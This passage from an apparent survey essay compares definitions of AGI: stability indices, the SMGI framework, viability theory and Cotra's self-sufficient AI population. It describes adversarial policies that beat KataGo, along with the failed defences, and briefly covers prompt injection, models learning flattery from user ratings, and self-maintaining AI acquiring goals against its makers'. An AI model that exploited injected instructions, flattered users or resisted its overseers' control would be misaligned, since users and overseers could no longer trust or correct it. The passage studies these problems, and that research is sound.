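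Error decay measures how well a system corrects itself. The system gets five attempts at a hard task, with a little feedback after each, and the index multiplies its overall improvement by a factor that shrinks if it gets worse between attempts. Suppose its error rates are 80, 60, 70, 40 and 20 per cent. It has removed three quarters of its initial errors. The changes between attempts add up to 80 percentage points, of which 10 were increases in error, so the index is 0.75 × (1 − 10/80), or about 0.66.

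The profile index uses correlation, so it misses changes in the overall level of the scores. If a system scores 80, 75, 70 and 85 in four domains and then 40, 37.5, 35 and 42.5 when somebody rewords the questions, every score has halved, but the correlation is exactly 1. Reynolds gives this example and adds a separate level measure, the ratio of the new average to the old one, which is 0.5 here. He says evaluators must always report it alongside the profile index.

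Reynolds then leaves the level measure out of his combined index, which is the cube root of the other three indices multiplied together. If rewording halves a system's scores but the system retains what it learns and corrects its errors perfectly, its combined index can still be 1. His sample rules for regulators also use this index. The highest tier, "general-purpose designation", requires a score above 90 and a combined index above 0.9, so a system that scored 92 on the ordinary test and 46 on a reworded one could qualify. Reynolds also wants evaluators to score systems with their supports weakened, but that would not detect a failure caused by rewording. Including the level measure as a fourth factor would lower that system's index to 0.84, below the required 0.9.

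The profile index has two further faults that Reynolds does not discuss. First, it is undefined for a system with full marks in every domain, because a flat profile has no highs and lows to correlate and the formula divides zero by zero. Close to full marks, small chance differences would dominate the result. Second, the index averages the correlations on a stretched scale, known as Fisher's z, on which values near 1 count very heavily. If a system's profile is almost unchanged under one condition (a correlation of 0.9999) and scrambled under another (a correlation of 0), its index is 0.99. With a plain average of the correlations, the index would be 0.75.

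Multiplying the indices solves the problem that weighting them did not. A system with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. A system that retains nothing gets about 0.01 even if it is otherwise perfect, so it would fail all of Reynolds's stability thresholds despite its 93 points for breadth.

He adds a test for supports such as search tools and long contexts. If weakening a support and then removing it each lower the score by less than 20 points, he counts the support as extending a real ability. If either step lowers the score by more than 30, he treats the support as a contortion that hides a missing ability. By this rule, a very short-sighted person whose reading score falls from 90 to 20 without glasses only appears to be able to read. Whether a support belongs to a system seems to depend more on how reliably the system has it than on what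 happens without it.

All of Reynolds's results are invented examples, and he says researchers need data from many models before setting thresholds. His most useful prediction is that if two systems have nearly equal breadth scores but combined indices at least 0.2 apart, the more stable one will do better in real use within six months. If it doesn't, he says, stability adds nothing to the ordinary test.

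### Stability while a system changes

Osmani (2026), in *SMGI*, uses stability in a sense suited to systems that keep learning. The Structural Model of General Intelligence (SMGI) is a mathematical framework that describes a learning system by six components: how it represents its inputs, which hypotheses it can form, which of them it favours in advance, how it evaluates results, which environments it faces, and how it uses memory. Most theories of learning hold several of these components fixed, but Osmani lets them change and asks what must stay under control while they do.

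He defines AGI by four conditions. The framework must still describe the system after any change of a declared type, such as a new tool. The system must remain dynamically stable as it adapts and moves between kinds of task. The range of patterns it can fit must stay bounded, because a learner that can fit anything may memorise noise. Finally, the system may change the standards it uses to judge results only through updates that pass a check.

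For dynamical stability, Osmani asks for a certificate of the kind engineers derive from the work of Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers look for a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If they find one, they know the system will settle after a disturbance. A certificate for a learning system would show that its adaptations stay within limits.

The condition on standards works similarly. Suppose an assistant learns from users' ratings and begins to treat flattery as a mark of a good answer. Osmani's procedure compares this proposed standard with a fixed set of requirements, which might include honesty, and adopts the nearest standard that satisfies them.

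A model with fixed weights does not drift, but it would have difficulty meeting Osmani's wider requirement that a general system be able to revise how it learns. His definition therefore requires both change and control over that change, which is a clearer target than abilities that merely last but much harder to apply. Nobody has a stability certificate for a human being, and people sometimes change their deepest standards without checking them against anything. Osmani says he uses "AGI" in a strictly formal sense and does not claim that any existing system qualifies. Whether a system qualifies also depends on which changes someone declares in advance, much as it depends on the choice of tasks in Majumdar's account.

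Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, make continuity a condition of intelligence for a more philosophical reason. In their example, a student says one day that the Earth is round and the next that it is flat, and cannot explain the change. They would not credit this student with understanding. A student who revised "round" to "slightly flattened at the poles" and gave a reason would have kept a continuous point of view. Wang and Ji think breadth grows out of this continuity and the abilities to create new concepts and reconcile them. Their standard would exclude a person with severe amnesia, who may be unable to say why yesterday's opinion was different.

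Dhar and colleagues reject "stability", but they are objecting to reliance on a fixed set of test tasks, which Reynolds rejects as well. He would draw the changed conditions at random for each evaluation and publish the details only afterwards, so that no company could train for them. Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure how "generally and dependably" a model performs. Their main disagreement with Reynolds is over whether intelligence exists as something beyond performance. Reynolds thinks it is a real cluster with mechanisms behind it, whereas Dhar and colleagues see no need to assume this.

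### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

Research on the board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a system can perform excellently on average and still have a serious weakness. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to enclose territory and to capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Programs have been stronger than any human since the late 2010s. They learned mainly by playing against themselves, which did not remove every weakness even though each new version had to beat the last.

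In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights and had to play by the normal rules.

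Their first adversary exploited a technicality in the rules used for computer Go, under which a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose moves directly from its network's output without looking ahead. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

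They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a much more serious attack. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing repair. A visit is roughly one position examined during search.

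| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Searching further helped, but it was not a practical defence, because at 10 million visits KataGo needed more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo.

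The adversary was a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Its success shows that a player can beat a champion without being the better player overall. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

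### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developers' own training on practice positions, which had run for longer by then. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training a new adversary against KataGo and then training KataGo against that adversary. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual design.

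| Defence | Search per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 visits | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

Each defence failed against an adversary trained after it. The attack in the first row was a new kind that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The other attacks used variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned about one to the next. Since the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

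The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and the attack that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that another ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. But finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so they could not generate enough variety to train on.

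Later work has reduced this weakness but has not shown that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid network that takes better account of the whole board, and reports that an adversary's success rate fell from 70 to 24 per cent. As with the earlier defences, the important test is whether a newly trained adversary would succeed more often. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a related fragility in small card games, where removing well-chosen moves from a self-taught program's options did far more damage than removing moves at random. In one family of games, the attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a small version to 4.8 times in a larger one.

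In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the deciding game as calm and territorial, so he seems to have won through ordinary good play. KataGo had plenty of search available, reportedly enough to weigh 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). Shin said before the match that humans cannot beat AI in an even game.

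The best player in the world thus needed a two-stone handicap to win a close match, while Pelrine, using the ring trick, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. They played different versions of the program, and the published attacks target no version later than May 2024, so they do not establish whether the trick would have worked on the version Shin faced.

### Do people do any better?

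Defenders of the breadth position can reply that human beings are brittle too, and that no person would have general intelligence if it required abilities that never fail under pressure. People reason badly after a night without sleep, confess to crimes they did not commit and send their savings to fraudsters. Shin lost his first game to KataGo after an odd second move that he thought was itself about a one-point mistake. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports him saying that the move made a month of preparation useless.

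This reply rules out any absolute standard of stability, but not a comparative one. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not. KataGo failed this test because it fell for the ring, which amateurs easily learn to avoid. Shin, by contrast, lost to an opponent who surprised him and then outplayed him, which no weak player could have done.

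The comparison is still somewhat unfair to machines. Wang and colleagues could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo, and nobody can do that to a person. If someone could copy a champion's brain, reset it after each game and search millions of games for a trick, they might well find one. But once Pelrine knew the trick, he could use it without such access, and it also worked on other Go programs. Every copy of a program also has the same blind spot, whereas different people aren't necessarily fooled by the same trick.

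People also learn from being fooled. A Go player who loses a large ring of stones will probably watch for that danger in the next game, while a program with fixed weights can keep losing the same way until its developers retrain it. KataGo's mistake persisted from one game to the next along with its abilities, which supports Reynolds's emphasis on durable learning and self-correction more than his emphasis on an unchanging profile.

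A breadth definition can include much of this, because an evaluator can add reworded questions, week-long delays and repeated attempts to the list of tasks. Burnell and colleagues already include learning and memory among their ten faculties. Deliberate attack is harder to include, because the attacker chooses the task after studying the system. Suppose KataGo wins every ordinary game but only 3 per cent of games against the ring adversary. If one game in a thousand is against the adversary, KataGo still wins 99.9 per cent overall, yet an opponent who knows the trick can use it in every game. A definition of AGI that requires robustness would therefore have to state it as a separate condition, such as a minimum cost for training an opponent that reliably beats the system. Tseng and colleagues use a measure of this kind, and Wang and colleagues think that with much more defensive training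 the cost of beating KataGo might become prohibitive.

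## Viability: defining AGI by the ability to keep functioning

Supporters of the viability position argue that a system that cannot keep itself going is not AGI. Animals and well-run companies regularly notice threats to their survival and respond to them, but supporters argue that a system could pass every test of capability without being able to do this. For example, a Go program that nobody could trick would still stop when its owner switched off the computer.

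The idea of viability comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations. Mathematicians and management theorists developed the idea long before anyone applied it to AGI.

### Essential variables

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive. In humans, these include body temperature and blood sugar. A person whose temperature stays above about 42 degrees will probably die, however intelligent they are. A language model also has essential variables, such as its power supply and the temperature of its chips, but its operator keeps them within limits.

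Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the number of different responses a regulator needs. Suppose a system has three possible responses to nine kinds of disturbance, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce the desired outcome for only one disturbance, so the system can handle at most three of the nine. It needs nine responses to reach the desired outcome every time.

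The law connects viability with breadth, because a system in varied surroundings needs a wide range of responses. But the range it needs depends on the dangers it meets. A cactus survives with very few responses because few kinds of disturbance reach it. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) also applies the law to testing and concludes that measured intelligence can be no more general than the tests that measure it.

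### The viability kernel

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, wanted a mathematics for economies and other large systems whose future nobody can predict. The usual tool, optimal control theory, rates each possible course of events and selects the best. Aubin pointed out that this assumes somebody is in charge, knows enough about the future to rate them, and makes all the decisions at the start. Viability theory allows any course that stays within given limits at every moment. In his example, consumers share scarce goods, and prices have to move so that total consumption never exceeds the supply. He reports that suitable prices exist if no consumer spends more than they earn.

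The central concept is the viability kernel. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, defines it as the set of starting states from which at least one available course keeps the system within its limits for ever. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a single number x describes a system, which fails if x goes below −4 or above 4. At each step the system chooses a control u, and its next state is

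$$x_{n+1} = 1.5\,x_n + u_n, \qquad |u_n| \le 1$$

Without control, the state's distance from zero grows by half at each step. A state of 2 would grow to 3, but the strongest downward control subtracts 1, so the system can stay at 2. From any state between −2 and 2, some control keeps the next state in that range, so the system can stay there forever.

A system that starts at 2.5 cannot stay within the limits. Even if it uses the strongest downward control at every step, it moves to 2.75, 3.125, 3.69 and then 4.53, which is outside them. Each step multiplies its distance above 2 by 1.5, and any weaker control takes it out sooner. The viability kernel is therefore the range from −2 to 2.

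A system at 2.5 is well inside its limits and might look fine to an observer, but it can already no longer last, so an alarm set to go off at 3.5 would be too late.

Aubin gives a test for systems that move in steps. A range is viable if, from every state in it, some control leads to a state in the same range. The full range from −4 to 4 fails because the lowest state the system can reach from 4 is 5. One can find the kernel by removing every state from which the next step must leave the range, then repeating the process with the smaller range. In the example, the upper end falls from 4 to 3.33, 2.89, 2.59 and 2.40, approaching 2. The state 2.5 is removed in the fourth round, and a system starting there fails at the fourth step.

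The system also has less freedom near the edge of the kernel. At 0 it can use any control and remain in the kernel. At 1 it must not push upwards by more than 0.5, and at 2 only the strongest downward control keeps it in the kernel. In his 1982 paper, Aubin connects this freedom with robustness, since a system with many workable controls is easier to regulate. When a system's present control is about to take it out of bounds, the system has to find another control or widen the limits. A company running out of cash, for example, might cut its costs or negotiate a larger overdraft.

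Disturbances shrink the kernel. If the surroundings also push the state by up to 0.5 in either direction at each step, and the system cannot predict the push, only starting states between −1 and 1 are safe.

### More power and an early end

Stronger control makes the kernel larger. If the system can choose any u between −2 and 2, it can hold its position even at 4, because 6 − 2 = 4. The whole range from −4 to 4 is then viable, so power can help a system last.

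But a system may use its power for something other than staying within the limits. Suppose the stronger controller gets a reward at each step equal to its new position, including the step that takes it outside the limits, after which it gets nothing. Suppose also that each reward counts for only 40 per cent as much as the same reward one step earlier. Starting from 0, the controller moves to 2 and then to 4. There it could push down with full force and collect 4 at every step for ever, for a discounted total of 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 and so on, or about 6.67. Pushing up instead would earn it 8 at once, so it pushes up and ends. A controller with half its strength would last for ever if it started at 0 and did nothing.

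Leaving is the best choice by the stronger controller's own standard, so it has not miscalculated. If it valued each reward at 90 per cent of the one before, holding its position would be worth 40 and it would stay. Whether a capable system remains viable therefore depends on its goals and how far ahead it looks, as well as on what it can do.

*Polyphonic Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar contrast between viability and optimality for systems made of several interacting parts. It allows each part to optimise locally, but judges the whole by whether it stays coherent, responds to constraints and can keep adapting.

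### Testing a property that has no end date

Aubin warns that no computer simulation can confirm that a system will remain viable forever, because every run stops after a finite number of steps. In the example, a system that starts at 2.001 and always uses its best control stays within the limits for 18 steps. If it starts at 2.000001, it lasts for 35 steps, so a tester who stopped after 30 would call it stable.

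Someone who knows the equation doesn't have to watch, because the one-step test proves that the range from −2 to 2 is viable. This partly answers the worry that viability is untestable. But nobody has such an equation for an AI system that depends on electricity markets, customers and courts. Even with one, the calculation might be impractical. Aubin says the tables of states needed to compute a kernel become very large once a system has more than four or five dimensions. With 100 possible values for each of five quantities, there are ten billion combinations.

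The result can also depend on whether the model treats time as continuous or as a series of steps. Aubin's example is a standard equation for population growth. In continuous time, a population that starts between 0 and its maximum stays in that range. In a common step-by-step version with a high enough growth rate, only populations that start at certain scattered values stay there. A claim that an AI system is viable would therefore be only as reliable as the model used to support it.

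### Beer's five functions

The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied cybernetics to organisations. He asked how a complex organisation can keep its identity and adapt when its surroundings produce more situations than any manager could inspect. His Viable System Model lists five functions an organisation must carry out to do this. The functions do not need separate departments, and one person in a small shop might perform all five.

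Fletcher and Khan use the model to argue that people who claim AGI is imminent confuse local capability with the viability of a whole system. They think current AI systems are strong in the first function, doing the work, because these systems can produce text, code and plans fluently. They interpret several familiar faults as weaknesses in the other four functions.

| Beer's function | What it does | Fault that Fletcher and Khan connect with it |
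|---|---|---|
| System one | Carries out the work | None; current models are strong here |
| System two | Coordinates the working units and damps conflicts between them | Prompt injection |
| System three | Regulates the inside and allocates resources | Prompt injection and hallucination |
| System four | Watches the outside world and prepares for change | Hallucination |
| System five | Maintains identity and purpose, and balances present against future | Sycophancy |

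Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Fletcher and Khan attribute it to a sense of identity too weak to withstand the wish to please. Hallucination is the confident invention of facts. They place it between systems three and four because they think it occurs when internal confidence becomes disconnected from a model of the outside world. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Fletcher and Khan regard this as a failure of coordination and internal regulation to protect the system from outside interference.

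Beer also thought an organisation needs emergency signals that bypass its normal reports, as pain does in a body. Fletcher and Khan count incident reports, security thresholds and emergency off switches as such signals. If a company buries these warnings among its routine figures, it can keep performing well until it fails. The signals also have to arrive fast enough for the organisation's environment.

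Beer's model also addresses how much autonomy an organisation's units should have. A completely autonomous unit would no longer belong to the organisation, but if units had no autonomy, the centre would have to direct every detail and could not cope. Fletcher and Khan apply this to AI agents, which are of little use if a person must approve every step and hard to hold accountable if nobody supervises them.

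### Does the diagnosis predict anything?

People investigating a failure can use the five functions to check which part of a system was supposed to notice the danger and whether it had any means of interrupting the work. Fletcher and Khan offer the model for this purpose and accept that Beer did not provide a definition of AGI. They say a system begins to look close to AGI when it can coordinate several abilities, sustain itself in changing surroundings and adapt without losing its identity or accountability. But they don't give a threshold, or a test that could show a function is missing.

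Without a test, it is too easy to match faults to functions after the fact. Sycophancy could just as well be a failure of system four, because the model misjudges what the user needs, or of system three, because nothing inside the model checks the answer. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on users' ratings will learn to flatter if users rate flattering answers highly, whether or not it has anything like an identity.

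The diagnosis could still yield predictions. Fletcher and Khan link both hallucination and prompt injection to system three. If they are right, improving internal regulation, for example by adding a separate process that checks the source of each claim and instruction, should reduce both faults and have less effect on sycophancy. If each fault could be reduced only by its own remedy, the five functions would be labels for unrelated problems.

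Fletcher and Khan also claim that these faults are symptoms of incomplete viability, not just product flaws that later versions will fix. That claim would be wrong if new models hallucinated and flattered much less after ordinary training, with no new organisation around them. Elsewhere in their report, they cite language models' near-zero scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as evidence that such models struggle with unfamiliar problems. Claude Opus 5 has since solved most of those puzzles. Solving puzzles is different from resisting manipulation, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a current weakness as structural.

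Results on ARC-AGI-3 support the viability position somewhat better. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the test when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves. This is consistent with Fletcher and Khan's view that performance depends on how a whole system is organised. It doesn't show that the better-organised system can keep itself running, since ARC Prize ran it and supplied everything it needed.

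### Lukin's preprints

Roman Lukin defines intelligence as viability in a series of unreviewed preprints from 2026. He argues that AI systems, institutions, states and civilisations are all "bounded adaptive systems", which persist only if they stay within a viable range as their complexity grows. He rejects both "benchmark breadth" and the ability to optimise as measures of intelligence. Under this definition, an AGI would be a system whose capabilities never grow beyond its ability to regulate itself.

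In another of the preprints, Lukin claims that exploration and learning arise as consequences of staying stable. This needs an extra assumption, because learning helps a system to survive only when its surroundings change in ways that no fixed rule covers. In the example with the limits at −4 and 4, a controller at 0 that faces no disturbances can stay viable for ever by doing nothing, so it has no reason to explore or learn. Disturbances would force it to react, but a fixed rule could handle simple ones.

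Lukin later extended the framework to systems that produce authoritative text without enough connection to reality. He describes intelligence as staying within a "truth-compatible" viable range. The added condition is necessary because false ideas can survive, as horoscopes have for more than two thousand years. But the definition then no longer rests on viability alone, and somebody has to decide how to measure truthfulness.

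In his abstracts, he promises measurable indicators of viability but reports no measurements of actual AI systems. For now, then, his work is better evidence that the viability position has supporters than that the position is correct.

### An agent that the world can damage

A more precise objection to the breadth position is that Legg and Hutter's mathematical framework for universal intelligence places the agent's computation outside its environment. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that this makes the agent immortal. The environment can withhold reward forever, which is one way to represent death, but it cannot erase the agent's memory, rewrite its program or take away its computer.

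Orseau and Ring say that an agent may tend to act very riskily if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or hardware. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, cannot even in principle predict that people will change its source code. Orseau and Ring also note that a real machine built to the same design would compute for ever without acting.

They put the agent into the world in two stages. First, they let the environment read and change the agent's program and memory. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. They then let the environment run the agent as well, so that the agent has only the computing power its surroundings provide. The value of an agent becomes

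$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here π with the subscript t is the agent's program and memory at step t. The other subscripts mark its history, either before that step or through it. ρ is the probability that the environment produces that program and memory, given the agent's history. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how good the history is, and γ sets how much each step counts. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the starting program with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length.

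Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a pattern of cells, part of which is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. It might have to learn about its surroundings to do so, and Orseau and Ring suggest its methods could be sophisticated.

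Survival is the goal in this example only because they chose that utility function. They mention another, in which the agent tries to maximise the number of live cells in the whole grid, and such an agent might do best by sacrificing itself. Their objection is a good reason to include damage in a theory of intelligence, since every real system can break, but it does not show that intelligence consists in avoiding damage.

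*Intelligence as Useful Structure* defines a score that can cover either purpose. What *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) calls adaptive reach is

$$A(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mu}\,[S_e(\pi)]$$

where S is the probability that system π stays viable in environment e, or achieves its goal there, and μ sets the weight of each environment. The paper acknowledges that physics does not determine which criterion to use, so somebody must choose it. The weights need choosing too. Suppose one system survives 99 per cent of ordinary years and 10 per cent of years with a long power cut, and another survives 90 and 60 per cent. If power cuts have a weight of 5 per cent, the first system scores 0.95 and the second 0.89. If they have a weight of 20 per cent, the scores are 0.81 and 0.84. People who adopt viability to escape arguments about task lists will therefore have similar arguments about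 lists of dangers.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency by giving credit for new skills only while the learner remains viable. As one option, it suggests multiplying the improvement by the system's viability on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that gained 30 points while its viability averaged 0.5 would get credit for 15, whereas one that gained 20 points at 0.9 would get 18. The paper's reason is that a system that learns quickly by destroying itself should not count as intelligent in the biological sense.

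### Having something at stake

Other supporters of the viability position start from living things. Bruiger argues that events matter to an organism because it depends precariously on its surroundings. Food matters to a fox because the fox will die without it. He describes organisms as autopoietic, meaning that they mainly produce themselves. A fox constantly replaces its cells, and the cells repair themselves. A machine might be able to repair itself, but its parts usually can't repair themselves.

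He concludes that only a system of this kind is an agent with purposes of its own, and that anything else is a tool whose intelligence belongs to the people who made or use it. Chollet made a similar point about chess programs that contain their programmers' knowledge. The argument is less convincing for KataGo, which plays Go better than anyone who built it. Its developers gave it the goal of winning, but they could not have given it a level of skill they did not have.

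Dependence on surroundings can't fully explain why things matter to a system. The heat of a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, so the flame maintains one of the conditions for its existence, but few people would say that anything matters to a flame. Bruiger's further requirements include an internal organisation through which the organism values events according to their effect on it. He thinks natural selection produced this organisation by removing whatever lacked it.

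*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) proposes a criterion that is easier to apply, under which a machine is viable in a real sense only if its operation depends on its own ability to maintain the conditions it needs to run. A thermostat set to 20 degrees fails this test because it goes on working even if the room stays at 15. *Cognition spaces* (2026) treats a related idea as a matter of degree. It measures how far a system is from irreversible failure and defines agency by how much the system's own choices affect that distance in future.

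In the numerical example, with controls of size at most 1, choices matter a great deal for a system at 1.5, which would leave its limits in three steps if it did nothing but can stay within them forever if it acts well. At 3.9, it will be outside them at the next step whatever it does.

By either standard, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger before the battery runs out has a little more at stake than a language model in a data centre. Fletcher and Khan compare language models with a bear, which stores fat and hibernates when food is scarce, and say that a model's awareness of resources, if any, is mostly imposed by its operators and infrastructure. Yet few people would call the vacuum cleaner more intelligent than the model, which suggests that having something at stake and being able to solve problems are different properties, whichever of them the name AGI should cover.

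Bruiger also argues that if engineers built an AI that truly maintained itself, it would have its own goals, which might conflict with its programmers'. He notes the paradox that people who want to extend their control by automating everything could lose it. If he is right, a definition of AGI that requires viability would cover only systems that many companies would have good reason not to build.

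### What has to survive?

Judging whether a system is viable requires deciding where it begins and ends. A commercial chatbot's boundaries could be drawn in at least four ways.

| Unit | Limits it has to stay within | Who keeps it there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An intact copy of the weights and a computer to run them | The operator |
| Product | Working servers, enough users, permission to operate | Engineers, sales staff and lawyers, with some help from software |
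| Company | Enough cash, employees and electricity | Managers and staff |
| Society | Enough food, energy and public order | Nearly everybody |

Keeping one of these units viable can require ending another. A company may stay within its limits by retiring a model that costs too much to run, as a body stays healthy by shedding old skin cells. The retirement is a failure to survive if the unit is the model, but a sign of good regulation if the unit is the company.

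This problem arises even in Orseau and Ring's simple grid. Once the agent starts to interact with the cells around it, the boundary between them may blur or disappear, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it started. Orseau and Ring say their framework lets people discuss what an agent is and what it means for one to live or die, but they don't settle these questions.

Beer held that every viable system contains smaller viable systems and belongs to a larger one, each with its own version of the five functions. Fletcher and Khan apply this idea to AI, imagining models within agents, agents within platforms, platforms within institutions, and institutions within a framework of regulation and infrastructure. They expect general intelligence to emerge from the whole arrangement, not from any single model. They also apply the viability standard to AI companies, which they think are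 generally too slow to govern their own products, too opaque to explain them and too exposed to commercial pressure to pause. A company could own a model close to AGI and still not be viable in Beer's sense. A country could also fail to be viable if it relies on foreign AI systems it can neither inspect nor replace.

Larger units fit the way people use AI. *Cognition spaces* treats a person and a tool, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, as a hybrid that lasts only as long as the person finds the tool useful. But a larger unit also contains more people, who do much of the work of keeping it going. A century-old bakery may carry out all five of Beer's functions without any AI. If it put a chatbot on its website, the bakery would still be viable and the chatbot would still depend on the baker to pay for it. The viability would belong to the machines alone only if the unit had no people in it, as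 in Cotra's self-sufficient AI population.

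## Self-sufficiency: AI that could continue without humans

The most concrete versions of the viability criterion are set in a world without people. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, both ask what AI systems could do if every human suddenly died.

In a post on X, reported in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, Buterin defined AGI as AI that could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had vanished, given a robot body to work with. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure. But he thought it captured the difference many people feel between AGI and the AI they are used to, which is a tool that constantly needs human input.

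Buterin defines superintelligence separately, as the point at which people no longer add to productivity. An AI could meet his definition of AGI long before then. If it kept power stations and factories running at half their present output, civilisation would continue, but human workers would still have been useful. Even AGI in his sense frightens him because it brings a risk of losing control, and he would rather developers built tools that make people more intelligent.

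Buterin's thought experiment gives the AI a robot body, so it tests only capability. Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) requires the robots and factories to already be in place.

### What Cotra's milestone requires

Cotra was responding to the policy writer Dean Ball, who had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed because the model could not, for example, run a profitable vending machine. But she tries to avoid the term "AGI", which she thinks is so vague that the dispute isn't very interesting.

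She proposed instead the milestone of a "completely self-sufficient AI population". The population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves after every human suddenly died, at least until they reached hard physical limits.

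To continue without humans, the AIs would need working power stations and data centres. These wear out, so robots would have to repair and eventually replace them.

The AIs might first fit more copies of themselves on their existing chips by training smaller models to imitate larger ones or by writing more efficient code. Cotra expects these efficiency gains to run out, after which the population could grow only by adding hardware. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and use lithography machines to make the wafers into chips. They would also have to build data centers and power stations.

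Growth would bring shortages, so the AIs would repeatedly have to find new sources of energy and raw materials. They would probably have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and perhaps prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids. Cotra thinks solving these problems would take them far beyond present human science. Their hardware might eventually consist of microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

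A simple calculation shows how much depends on repair. Suppose a robot works for L years, and building one takes c robot-years of work, including its share of the mining, transport and power. Robots can spend only a fraction s of their time building other robots, because chips, data centres and power stations take up the rest. Over its working life, each robot then builds

$$R = \frac{sL}{c}$$

new ones. If R is below 1, the population shrinks. With s at one half and c at two years, a robot that lasts ten years builds 2.5 successors, and one that lasts four years builds exactly one. A robot that lasts one year builds only a quarter of a successor, so ten million of them would dwindle to about 10,000 in five years. These numbers are invented, but they show that such a population could look busy for years although it was outside its viability kernel from the start.

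### Why deployment counts

Cotra's milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Companies might have AI that could run every power station through robots but still leave the work to human crews. If the crews died, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed, though she says they might find a creative solution.

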